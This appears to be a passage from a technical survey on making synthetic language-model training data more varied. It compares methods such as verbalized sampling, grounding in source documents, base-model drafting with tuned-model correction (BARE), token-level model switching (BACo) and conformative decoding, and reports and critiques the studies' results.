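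| How the questions were requested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
| "Another one", in a continuing conversation | 33.2% |
| Five in a list | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, then five more, and so on | 37.5% |

Training on questions requested one at a time made the student models slightly worse. Requesting a plain list instead raised the score by 3.7 points, and requesting probabilities as well raised it by another 1.8. The best score came from asking for further sets of five in the same conversation, but nobody tested this without probabilities, so the last gain could come from having the earlier questions in the conversation.

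Liu and colleagues left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did no better than asking for all answers. They tested both approaches with the request in the user's message and with the system prompt format that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used. The table shows diversity coverage after 200 answers to open questions.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's message | 26.1% | 24.8% |
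| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities helped slightly in the system prompt and hurt in the user's message. For GPT-4o, the placement of the request mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. Liu and colleagues asked for every possible answer rather than five, and most of their answers were short, like the jokes for which a plain list was already nearly as good as one with probabilities. The two studies are therefore compatible. A developer can ask for a plain list when the items are short, but probabilities are probably worth adding for stories and other long texts, since they add only a few tokens.

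### Grounding each text in a document

With all these prompts, the model still has to supply the content. In grounded generation, each prompt contains a different real document, and the model rewrites it or uses it as material. A million documents give a million different prompts, and the model can't easily ignore the document in each one because the task is about it.

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite unsuitable text so that it is fit for training. For each text x, the model should write a version y that meets a stated criterion, such as containing no private information, while changing x as little as possible.

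In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from a 4chan forum notorious for abuse to remove the offensive content and keep the rest. For comparison, it also wrote 100,000 short conversations without any source text. The researchers then took a random sample of 10,000 from each dataset and compared pairs of texts within each sample using ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences two texts share.

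| Dataset | Average ROUGE-2 overlap | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.0037 | – |
| Rewritten messages | 0.0038 | 1.1 |
| Conversations without a source | 0.012 | 0.99 |

The conversations without a source overlapped three times as much as the rewritten messages, which were almost as varied in wording as the originals. On a map of the embeddings, the conversations without a source also formed dense clusters that the other two datasets lacked. Rewriting lowered the average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of the conversations without a source.

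This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of grounding. A model told to change the source texts as little as possible will preserve most of their variety, and the ungrounded conversations came from simple prompting, without personas or verbalized sampling. Still, Jiang and colleagues show that a tuned model can clean up a varied collection without making it uniform, which gives developers both the quality and the diversity they want.

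### Rephrasing web pages for pretraining

Developers use the same idea on a much larger scale when they have a model rephrase web pages for pretraining, for example as lessons or as questions and answers. If the page supplies the content, the choice of model should matter less than when a model writes from scratch.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, source data and generators of various sizes, and trained student models of 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters on the output. The generator needed about 1 billion parameters, but the gains from using 12 or 27 billion did not justify the extra compute. For most prompts, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had no consistent advantage over the 1-billion-parameter version, whether the source pages were good or bad. This contradicts earlier work on the REWIRE method, which held that rephrasing needs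 large models.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) found similar benefits with generators from several model families, and a generator's own quality did not predict the quality of its data. These studies measured how well student models learned from the data rather than how diverse it was, so they give only indirect evidence that the documents preserve variety.

Rephrased text is more useful mixed with ordinary web text than on its own. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text did notably worse in many subject areas, especially with small amounts of data.

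### Where grounding fails

Grounding does not help when suitable documents do not exist, as with support conversations about an unreleased product or texts in a language with little written material. The developer can instead supply structured facts, such as the product's features and a list of possible faults, but someone has to write them.

Grounding is also less useful when the source collection is small or one-sided. If a developer generates 10,000 drafts from 50 documents, each document has to yield 200 texts, so variety again depends on how much the model's outputs differ within each prompt. A model can rewrite forum posts to be more polite, but it can't turn them into a balanced set of maths problems.

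Rewriting can also damage the source text or leak private information from it. In a test with 108 kinds of private information, Gemini removed 99% of the private items, but about a fifth of its changes affected harmless numbers. When it anonymised program code, it sometimes replaced variable names, which can break a program. Rewriting a dataset also takes a lot of computation, in the worst case about a third as much as training a model on it, though using smaller rewriting models can reduce this.

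### A million poems

A developer without source documents can still vary the subject and form of each request. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen tuned models then each answered all 70,680 prompts, producing 1.13 million poems.

Even with so many different prompts, the poems were highly repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Together, eleven models wrote 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light", although the prompts didn't ask for titles. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published poems.

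But the models also used many rare words and rhymes. Even the least varied model produced 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other, and the most varied produced 20,077. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write diverse poems but usually don't, and they recommend making specific, unusual requests. They did not judge the poems' quality, and some of the rare "words" were errors, such as "eting", which was left over when a model split "fleeting" with a dash.

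This is some evidence that tuned models have a few common choices and a long tail of rarer ones, rather than only a short list. It is not conclusive, because the varied prompts may account for many of the rare words, and sampling one prompt a million times might produce far fewer.

If a model's output has a long tail, drawing many samples and removing duplicates can recover it. Suppose half of the output is spread evenly over 100 stock texts and the other half over 9,900 rare ones. After 1,000 drafts, a developer who keeps one copy of each text will have about 590 texts, 17% of them stock. After 10,000 drafts, the developer will have about 4,000, only 2.5% of them stock. The share of drafts kept falls from 59% to 40%, but the dataset becomes much more even.

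Real texts are rarely identical, so developers remove near-duplicates instead. For Magpie, Xu and colleagues measured the distance from each request to its nearest neighbour in an embedding space and used this to remove repetitions. Such a filter would not solve the problem with "light", because two poems can share a favourite word and still differ enough for the filter to keep both. To reduce habits like this, a developer needs to limit how many texts contain a given word, opening or plot, much as the running count did for names. As with DivPO, favouring rare texts also requires a quality check.

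### Content and surface detail

The strongest evidence that a prompt can change content comes from methods that make the model use particular material. In the experiment on names, every story had to include five given pictures in order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a companion study in which the share of near-duplicate stories was 38% with the pictures and 71% without them, regardless of the naming method.

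Grounding changes content for the same reason, since a different document supplies different facts. Lists and verbalized sampling can also change content, but only within what the model has learned and will write. Magpie changes the topics of the requests, while the answers keep the model's usual style. Personas and lists of banned words mostly change surface detail. A persona could change more if the prompt made the model use something specific to that person's work, such as a nurse's dosage chart, but the prompt would then be supplying source material.

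A developer can check whether samples differ only on the surface by removing the names, jobs and settings and comparing what is left. For example, a problem about a nurse who gives 3 patients 12 tablets each and one about a baker who fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each both reduce to 3 × 12, so a student model learns the same arithmetic from either.

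## Combining a base model with a tuned one

A base model's drafts can give a tuned model something new to write about, just as prompts and source documents can. Zhu and colleagues have a base model draft each item and a tuned model correct it, a method they call Base-Refine, or BARE. Other researchers combine the two models within a single text, word by word.

### Drafting with one model and correcting with the other

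In BARE's first step, the base model receives three real examples and continues the pattern. Every draft uses the same prompt, so the variety comes from the model's sampling. In the second step, a tuned model revises the drafts one at a time. For maths, its instructions are to improve the problem, bring its style closer to the examples, clear up ambiguities and correct errors. They also include the sentence "Do not change the theme of the problem."

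In one draft, 45 pupils are going on a trip in buses that hold 23, and the question is how many buses the school must rent. The draft's answer is one, because the other 22 pupils can take the school's van, which the question never mentioned. The tuned model kept the school trip but added the condition that the school has no other vehicle and changed the answer to two buses.

The tuned model receives only one draft at a time, so it can't detect repetition across the dataset, such as fifty problems about buses. The variety therefore has to come from the base model. On maths problems, the average similarity was 0.313 for the base model's drafts and 0.305 after the tuned Llama model had corrected them, compared with 0.421 for problems that the tuned model wrote itself. The indistinguishability rate, which is how often a judge model fails to pick out the synthetic text, rose from 44% to 54%.

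Correction sometimes reduced variety. The base model's emails had an average similarity of 0.350, compared with 0.450 for the tuned Llama model's own emails. When the tuned model corrected the base model's emails, their similarity rose to 0.406, which removed more than half of the base model's advantage. Correcting the same drafts with GPT-4o raised their similarity only to 0.356.

### Results on six tasks

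Zhu and colleagues tested BARE on six tasks. For four of them, they generated 1,000 items and used these to fine-tune a small instruction-tuned Llama model. They used a 1-billion-parameter model for the maths problems of GSM8K and an 8-billion-parameter model for the other three tasks: predicting a program's output from a description of what it should do, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and answering yes, no or maybe to questions about medical abstracts. For the remaining two tasks, spotting spam emails and matching messages to twenty newsgroups, they generated 500 texts and used these to train a classifier from BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

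The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent, except for spam, where it shows F1, which combines missed spam and false alarms into one score out of 100. The sizes are those of the Llama 3.1 models that generated the data.

| Task and generator size | Before training | Tuned data | Base data | Base drafts, tuned Llama corrects | Base drafts, GPT-4o corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 8B | 21.8 | – | 19.2 | 24.8 | 32.8 |
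| Maths, 70B | 21.8 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Program outputs, 8B | 18.6 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Program outputs, 70B | 18.6 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Wikipedia questions, 8B | 33 | 49 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| Wikipedia questions, 70B | 33 | 55 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| Medical questions, 8B | 53 | 72 | 68 | 73 | 72 |
| Medical questions, 70B | 53 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 63 |
| Newsgroups, 8B | – | 26 | 41 | 40 | 44 |
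| Newsgroups, 70B | – | 30 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| Spam, 8B | – | 75.3 | 79.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Spam, 70B | – | 84.8 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 84.6 |

The maths row for 8B has no tuned score because the tuned 8B model's output degenerated. In the other 11 rows, data that the tuned Llama model had corrected scored higher than data from the tuned model alone in eight and lower in three.

Many of these differences are too small to mean much, because the Wikipedia and medical tests had only 100 questions each. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The paper's abstract reports an 18.4% improvement over RAFT, an established method of generating questions about documents. This figure refers to the rise from 49% to 58% on the Wikipedia test, a difference of nine questions.

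The maths, newsgroup and spam tests had 500 items each, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. With the 70B models, the gains of 12 points on maths and 19 on newsgroups are far too large to be chance, as is the gain on spam with the 8B models. The loss of nearly 8 points on spam with the 70B models is probably also real, and it occurred on the task where correction had removed much of the variety.

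The newsgroup result shows why both steps matter. The 70B base model's messages were more varied than the tuned model's (an average similarity of 0.16, versus about 0.25), yet classifiers trained on the two sets performed equally poorly. Only classifiers trained on the corrected drafts did much better.

On program outputs, the base models' items were less varied than the tuned models', the reverse of the usual pattern. The 70B base model's items had an average similarity of 0.477, against 0.389 for the tuned model's, because the base model copied phrases from its examples. The 8B base model's items were also more alike than the tuned model's, and the judge could more easily tell they were synthetic. Even so, the student trained on them scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained on the tuned model's items. With 442 test questions, that difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason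 not to choose a generator by similarity and detectability alone.

Zhu and colleagues attribute BARE's losses to the corrector, since a model that writes good data may be bad at improving another model's. Using GPT-4o as the corrector did repair the small losses on program outputs and Wikipedia questions. But it did worse than the tuned Llama model on medical questions, where the 70B base model's drafts were unusually repetitive and the judge spotted 69% of them. After GPT-4o's corrections, the judge still spotted 60%, and the student scored 63%, ten points lower than with uncorrected drafts.

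They also fine-tuned the maths student on 1,000 real problems from GSM8K's training set. It scored 26.6%, well below the 35.8% it reached when trained on drafts that GPT-4o had corrected. The real problems match the real distribution by definition, so fidelity can't explain the synthetic data's advantage. GPT-4o may write solutions that a small model learns from more easily.

### How much the base model contributes

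Unlike ordinary generation, BARE uses a base model and checks every item a second time. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhu and colleagues had the tuned 70B Llama model write the maths drafts instead, then corrected them as before. The table shows the students' accuracy.

| Who wrote the drafts | No correction | Corrected by tuned Llama | Corrected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama | 17.8% or 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
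| Base Llama | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The top-left cell has two values because the paper's tables differ. The main maths results give 17.8%, and the table for this experiment gives 22.4% for what should be the same data. The scores for base data and for problems by GPT-4o alone are also 22.4%, so that figure could be a copying error.

With either corrector, starting from base drafts rather than tuned ones added 4 to 5 points. Each gain is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference, but the two are similar. Correcting the base drafts added more, 7 points with Llama and 13 with GPT-4o. A developer who has only tuned models can therefore get much of BARE's benefit by having one of them correct its own drafts.

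This affects the paper's most striking claim, a 101% improvement over tuned data on maths. The figure comes from comparing 35.8% with 17.8%, which combines the effects of base drafts, a second pass and a stronger model in that pass. It also uses the lower of two baselines. The improvement over the other, GPT-4o's own problems (22.4%), is 60%. Only the comparison with tuned drafts that GPT-4o corrected isolates the effect of the base model, and there the improvement is 16%.

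Correcting the tuned model's drafts left their average similarity almost unchanged, at 0.422. The judge failed to spot these problems 63% of the time when Llama had corrected them and 70% when GPT-4o had, compared with 54% and 64% for BARE's corrected base drafts. The student still learned more from the base drafts, which suggests that their variety compensated for their somewhat lower quality.

### Whether prompts, temperature or more examples do as well

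A better prompt for the tuned model might make the base model unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o, because the tuned Llama models often failed to follow them. The table shows the accuracy of the maths student model and the average similarity of the data. Lower similarity means more varied data.

| Source of the data | Similarity, emails | Similarity, maths | Maths student |
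|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 0.574 | 0.427 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, with personas | 0.580 | 0.308 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, shown earlier items | 0.511 | 0.398 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, several in one reply | 0.363 | 0.347 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, examples drawn from a larger pool | 0.511 | 0.463 | – |
| Base Llama 70B, uncorrected | 0.350 | 0.313 | 22% |
| Base Llama 8B, GPT-4o corrects | 0.379 | 0.295 | 33% |

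None of the prompts performed nearly as well as BARE on maths, even though BARE used the small base model here. Personas made the problems look as varied as the base model's but raised the student's score by only about 2 points, possibly because personas change names and jobs more than arithmetic.

BARE also came first on the other three question-answering tasks in the paper's chart of this comparison. Its lead on medical questions is doubtful, because BARE scored 79% in the chart but the same combination of models scored 72% in the appendix, and GPT-4o alone scored 71%.

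Temperature made little difference. All base models ran at 0.7, while the tuned ones usually ran at the highest temperature that still gave coherent data, which was 1.0 for Llama and 1.2 for GPT-4o. So the base models' extra variety did not come from a higher temperature. For three tasks, the researchers also generated data with the tuned 8B model at lower temperatures.

| Task | Tuned, 0.5 | Tuned, 0.7 | Tuned, 1.0 | BARE |
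|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 42% | 50% | 49% | 58% |
| Medical questions | 75% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Program outputs | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The lowest temperature worked best on two of the three tasks, and on medical questions it slightly beat BARE. This is more evidence that extra randomness in a tuned model doesn't automatically help a student model. But the test covered only one small model and no temperature above 1.

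More examples made a much bigger difference. In another maths experiment, each prompt used three problems drawn at random from a pool, which the researchers enlarged from 3 problems to 3,000. With a pool of three, the student scored 17.8% when trained on the tuned 70B model's data and 29.8% when trained on BARE's. With the next larger pool, the scores were 28.4% and 33.0%. From about 100 problems on, neither method was consistently better, and with 3,000 both reached 33.4%.

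BARE may therefore have an advantage over a tuned model only when the developer has very few examples. The latest version of the paper, from May 2025, limits its claims to this situation, as does a machine learning workshop version, *Leveraging Base Language Models for Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*. A hundred school maths problems are easy to find or write, but in fields such as clinical research, where each example may need an expert, a developer may have only three. The number of examples at which the two methods perform equally well could also depend on the size of the dataset, since 100 examples were a tenth of the 1,000 items generated here.

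The same version reports a test with 10,000 generated items instead of 1,000, using the 8B models. BARE still scored highest, with 23.3% on program outputs, against 18.1% for tuned data and 19.2% for base data, and 65.8% on medical questions, against 64.5% and 51.2%. But every score was lower than the corresponding score with a tenth of the data, and the base data left the student slightly worse at medical questions than it was before training. The students went through the larger sets twice instead of four times, so they still trained on five times as many examples in total.

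### Mixed generation in telecommunications

*Think Less, Label Better*, a 2025 study from the network equipment maker Ericsson, shows how many items each approach wastes under a strict standard. The researchers wanted questions and step-by-step answers about repairing faults in mobile networks. They chose 41 topics about power failures and set the software to write ten items for each.

For each item, a search system found three relevant passages in Ericsson's technical documents. A base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, then drafted a question and answer, using three examples from a set of 50 that experts had checked. The system searched again with the drafted question, and the tuned Qwen3-8B rewrote the item using the passages from that search. For comparison, the researchers also ran the process with only the base model and with only the tuned one.

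Qwen3-8B also judged the finished items. To pass, an item needed a question answerable from the passages and an answer fully supported by them. The answer also had to address the question and name specific alarms, counters or settings that appear in the passages.

| | Base only | Tuned only | Base drafts, tuned rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
| Items that passed | 13 | 303 | 273 |
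| Share that passed | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Drafts per usable item | about 30 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Average similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Indistinguishability rate | 69% | 86% | 75% |

A developer who needs 1,000 usable items would need to generate roughly 30,000 with the base model, 3,000 with the mixed method or 1,300 with the tuned model. The mixed method also rewrites each item, so 1,000 usable ones take about 6,000 model calls, not counting any checking, but its questions are clearly more varied than the tuned model's. The base model's figure of 0.35 is less useful because 13 items are too few to train on, however varied they are.

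The mixed method had an indistinguishability rate of 75%, the same rate a perfect imitation of the expert set would have. The tuned model's rate of 86% suggests that its items were more typical than the experts' own.

Rewriting fixed many drafts but not most of them. One likely reason is that the tuned model can improve an answer but can't do much about a question that the documents don't answer. Cutting the documents into passages of uniform length raised the mixed method's pass rate to 49.3% but slightly reduced variety (a similarity of 0.51).

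The researchers repeated the comparison with documents that set out mobile network standards, and the order changed.

| | Base only | Tuned only | Base drafts, tuned rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that passed | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| Drafts per usable item | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Average similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Here the mixed method had the highest pass rate, and its output was as varied as the base model's. The base model also wasted far fewer drafts than before, so the figure of 30 drafts per usable item, which comes from one set of documents and one filter, is a poor basis for planning a budget.

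The comparison is harder to interpret because the base model was almost twice the size of the tuned one, and because the tuned model judged its own outputs, which may have raised its pass rate. The study also didn't train a student model on the dataset, so it can't show whether the mixed method's extra variety was worth the extra drafts.

### Switching models from word to word

BARE corrects a draft only after the base model has finished it. By then, the draft may be so flawed that the corrector has to replace most of it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* introduces base-aligned collaboration (BACo), where "aligned" means tuned. BACo lets the tuned model step in while the text is still being written.

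Both models read the text so far, and a simple rule decides which of them writes the next word. The best of the rules tested works like this:

1. The tuned model writes the first token, since a bad start is hard to recover from.
2. At the end of each word, the software checks whether the next token is likely to be punctuation or formatting, such as a line break. If so, the tuned model writes it.
3. Otherwise, the software looks up the probability of the base model's favourite next token. If this is below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next word. If not, the tuned model does.
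4. The text ends only when the tuned model's most likely next token is the end marker.

Suppose γ is 0.3. After "Once upon a", the base model might give "time" a probability of 98%. This is above γ, so the tuned model writes the next word, but either model would write "time". After "there lived a", the base model's most likely next word might have a probability of only 8%. This is below γ, so the base model writes the next word, and many words would be reasonable. The rule therefore uses the base model's randomness where it is least likely to harm the text. In practice, the base model wrote most at the beginning of a text and less as the text went on.

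The threshold, γ, controls how much of the text each model writes. At 0 the tuned model writes everything, and at 1 the base model writes nearly everything. The paper gives a series of five-sentence stories about a girl and her dog. The tuned model alone wrote 146 tokens about Lily and her golden retriever Max. At γ = 0.1, the story was about as long but had a different girl, Sarah, in a small town called Dogwood. At γ = 0.6, it was only 59 tokens long and stopped before much happened.

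The researchers tested BACo with Llama 3 8B on short open-ended requests, real chatbot conversations and long stories. They ran each method at a range of settings and plotted diversity against quality, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They averaged the areas under the curves. An area of 1 would mean the tuned model's normal quality with the greatest possible diversity.

| Method | Short requests | Conversations | Long stories |
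|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at various temperatures | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.152 |
| Tuned model at various temperatures | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.194 |
| Nudging | 0.176 | 0.408 | 0.199 |
| BACo | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.271 |

In Nudging, an earlier method, the base model writes and the tuned model inserts occasional tokens. BACo beat it by a wide margin on short requests but only narrowly on conversations. On long stories, BACo's lead came from variety of wording, and Nudging was slightly ahead on measures of meaning alone (0.194 to 0.174). Nudging also had the larger area with another pair of models, from the OLMo 2 family (0.281 to 0.236). These exceptions are not visible in the paper's main result, a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality, because it is an overall figure for the best rule.

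The choice of rule mattered less than one might expect. When the software chose between the models at random, the area on short requests was 0.451, close to the best rule's 0.474. The paper attributes this mostly to variety of wording. But on measures of meaning, random switching still scored 0.409, compared with 0.452 for the best rule and 0.397 for the probability rule without the punctuation check. Random switching did fail completely on one measure, semantic entropy, which groups outputs by meaning.

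Having a base model in the pair did matter. Switching between two tuned models by the same rule gave an area of only 0.014.

BACo also produced varied outputs more often than min-p and top-p, two sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. The researchers regard outputs with a similarity below 0.6 as genuinely varied. With the tuned Llama 3.1 70B and settings that gave BACo and min-p the same average quality, 15% of BACo's outputs met that threshold, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

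Four computer science students rated BACo's answers to short requests 4.04 out of 5 for quality and the tuned model's 2.83, and they found BACo's answers more varied in 79% of comparisons. However, the researchers had adjusted both systems until their automatic quality scores matched. In the published example, this meant running the tuned model at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three emails ended in gibberish. The ratings are good evidence that BACo works better than raising the tuned model's temperature, but they don't show that it writes better than a tuned model at its usual settings.

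The researchers report that BACo gave more varied solutions than the tuned model at the same accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. However, they measured variety over all solutions, so some of the variety may come from wrong ones.

Because it runs two models, BACo took 22.9 seconds per text, compared with 9.8 for the tuned model alone, and needed nearly twice the memory. It also stopped early in some cases, especially when the threshold favoured the base model. One of ten requested jokes consisted of the words "Here's one for ya." Someone making a dataset could catch most of these cases by discarding very short texts.

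### Blending the two models' probabilities

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combine the models more cautiously. Their method, conformative decoding, lets both models influence every token but gives the tuned model a veto. The software first applies a truncation rule to the tuned model's probabilities. In the experiments this was top-p with p = 0.95. Each token that survives then gets the score

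γ log p_tuned + (1 − γ) log p_base

and the software turns the scores back into probabilities. This amounts to multiplying p_tuned^γ by p_base^(1 − γ) and rescaling. At γ = 0.5, the setting used in the paper, it is the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

Suppose the tuned model gives three possible names for a character probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the base model gives them 30%, 30% and 10%. Top-p keeps the first two, and adding the base model changes the ratio between them from 92:8 to 77:23. The third name never appears, even though the base model gives it 10%. Wherever the tuned model gives one token 95% or more, top-p keeps only that token and the base model has no effect.

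There is a neat connection with the theory of preference tuning, which ideally multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. If the base model is the reference, blending the two models gives, before rescaling,

π_base^(1 − γ) × (π_base × exp(R/β))^γ = π_base × exp(γR/β)

which is the model that tuning would have produced with a penalty of β/γ. A value of γ = 0.5 therefore doubles the penalty after the fact, with no new training. In the earlier example with four answers, where tuning cut the effective number of choices from 3.3 to 1.8, it would bring the number back up to 2.3. Real models fit this only roughly, because the reference usually already has supervised fine-tuning and the blending happens token by token.

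In the formula, a higher γ gives the tuned model more weight, which normally reduces diversity. The paper says that a higher γ would increase diversity, which is the opposite of the formula's normal effect. This mistake doesn't affect its results, because it tested only γ = 0.5.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on story writing with five pairs of models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 53 writing prompts from an internet forum and generated 50 stories per prompt, giving the models the first 20 tokens of a different human story for each one. Variety among stories for the same prompt rose significantly for Gemma 2, Mistral and two generations of OLMo. The stories remained as similar to human ones as before, or became slightly more similar.

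They describe the gains as modest, and for Llama 3.1 8B the variety of wording within each prompt fell. That model had lost the least variety in tuning, so there may have been little to restore. Blending before truncation gave larger gains but often produced poor text.

Neither token-level study trained a student model, so the methods' value for synthetic data is still unknown. The methods also restrict which models a developer can combine. Conformative decoding needs both models' probabilities for the same tokens at every step, so in practice a developer has to download the base and tuned versions of one model and run them together. BARE passes only finished text from one model to the other, so a developer can pair a small open base model with a commercial one such as GPT-4o.

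## What happens to models trained on the data

How much a student model gains from variety or quality in its training data depends on its task. A classifier that separates praise from complaints may need only a few thousand clear examples of each. Variety matters more when synthetic text replaces real text that can't be shared, such as patient records, because the dataset should then include unusual and clumsily written examples too.

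### Film reviews from matched models

*EPSVec* deals with private collections of this kind. In one comparison, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote film reviews like those on IMDb, with no real reviews in the prompt. The tuned model kept starting its reviews the same way, but a judge model scored them above the real ones because they were more fluent and grammatical.

The tuned model's reviews were also too easy to classify. A BERT classifier trained on real reviews correctly labeled 90.7% of real reviews as positive or negative, but it correctly labeled nearly all of the tuned model's. Real reviews often mix praise and criticism. One of the paper's sample reviews from the base model does too, complaining about a greasy $27 steak and then calling the restaurant an excellent addition to the district. A sample from the tuned model tells readers in capitals to stay away from a car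 repair shop. A company that tested its classifier on reviews like the tuned model's would expect almost no errors, but the classifier would get nearly one in ten real reviews wrong.

The base model is harder to keep on task, so the researchers put the same two examples in every prompt. To find these examples, they have the base model write a large pool of candidate reviews. An embedding model matches each real review to its nearest candidate, and the candidates with the most matches become the examples. These show the base model the right format and tone without including any real review in the prompt.

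The system adds random noise to the match counts to protect privacy. It also steers the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. This vector is the average difference between real and synthetic texts, plus more noise.

The table shows how each part affects film reviews. MAUVE measures fidelity, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The student is a BERT classifier trained on the synthetic reviews and tested on real ones.

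| Source of the reviews | MAUVE | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, description only | 19.2 | 83.2% |
| Base model, two candidates chosen without matching | 11.4 | 73.9% |
| Base model, two best-matched candidates | 28.6 | 86.3% |
| The same, with steering | 67.8 | 84.7% |
| Tuned model, two best-matched candidates | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| The same, with steering | 7.8 | 86.8% |
| Real reviews | 89.3 | 90.7% |

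Badly chosen examples were worse than none, since a base model imitates whatever it is shown. The MAUVE scores are useful only for ranking. They come from a strict setting, and the steered base model would score close to 100 with a common looser one.

### High fidelity without better classifiers

The researchers repeated the comparison on four collections, using the full method with both kinds of model and a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. Each generator produced 2,000 texts.

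| Collection | MAUVE, tuned | MAUVE, base | Student, tuned data | Student, base data | Student, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.4 | 72.3 | 86.9% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 12.8 | 62.9 | 75.8% | 83.8% | 93.6% |
| Biology abstracts | 35.8 | 62.2 | 86.4% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Reviews of conference papers | 11.9 | 33.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | 73.2% |

The base model's texts were much closer to the real ones in all four collections, but they produced a clearly better student only for Yelp. Even there, the closer match may not be the reason. On Yelp, texts from the tuned model with an older privacy method scored 8.9 on MAUVE, and texts from the base model with a newer version of the method scored 69.8, yet the students trained on them were almost equally accurate, at 91.0% and 91.3%.

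A classifier only has to learn what separates the classes. It may learn which words signal praise just as well from exaggerated reviews as from realistic ones, and it loses little if the rarest kinds of review are missing.

Synthetic data needs to resemble real data more closely when it is used for testing than for training. A classifier trained on real conference reviews predicted the recommendation correctly for 73.1% of real reviews, 78.7% of the base model's reviews and 92.3% of the tuned model's. In all four collections, the base model's texts gave a closer estimate of accuracy on real texts than the tuned model's did.

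Both kinds of model in this comparison ran at a temperature of 1.6, which may not show either at its best. At that temperature, the tuned model's film reviews scored only 5.2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.7 for the real reviews. Results also varied with the base model. With two fixed examples and no steering, MAUVE on Yelp ranged from 27.0 for Gemma 3 4B to 72.7 for Olmo 3 7B, and the students' accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 89.1%.

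### Changing the variety of maths problems

Maths makes different demands, because a student has to solve problems it has never seen. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, tested how much the variety of the training problems matters. They first split the distance between a synthetic set and a reference set into two parts:

fidelity = exp(−a/κ)

diversity = exp(−(w − a)/κ)

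Here a is the average distance from each synthetic text to its nearest reference text, and w is the average distance when the matching has to use every reference text equally. The constant κ is the average distance between two reference texts.

Suppose half of the reference problems are about shopping and half are about travel, and the distance between two problems is 0 if they share a topic and 1 if they don't. If every synthetic problem is about shopping, a is 0, while w and κ are both 0.5, so fidelity is a perfect 1 but diversity is only 0.37.

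GPT-4.1 rewrote problems from GSM8K, and GPT-5 wrote the solutions. The researchers made seven training sets, varying only the number of original problems, from 0.1% of GSM8K's training problems, each rewritten 999 times, to 10%, each rewritten nine times. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model on each set.

The student's accuracy correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.97) but not significantly with fidelity. Since the same models wrote every set in the same way, quality should have been similar throughout. This is good evidence that variety can matter by itself, but the range of diversity was extreme. Few developers would build a dataset from seven or eight problems, and the correlation doesn't show how much a student would gain from the smaller difference in diversity between a base and a tuned generator.

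A student model trained on one rewrite of each original problem did better than one trained on the originals. An instruction-tuned model wrote all the rewrites, so a tuned generator can produce very useful data if the source material supplies the variety.

### Variety in pretraining

An earlier study found a similar pattern in pretraining. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, collected 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and used tuned models, mainly GPT-4o, to write texts about them. They mixed these texts with 34 billion tokens of real text and pretrained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

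To measure diversity, a language model sorted ten random texts at a time into groups. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, averaged over 5,000 rounds. Five groups of two would score 2.5, and two groups of five would score 0.4.

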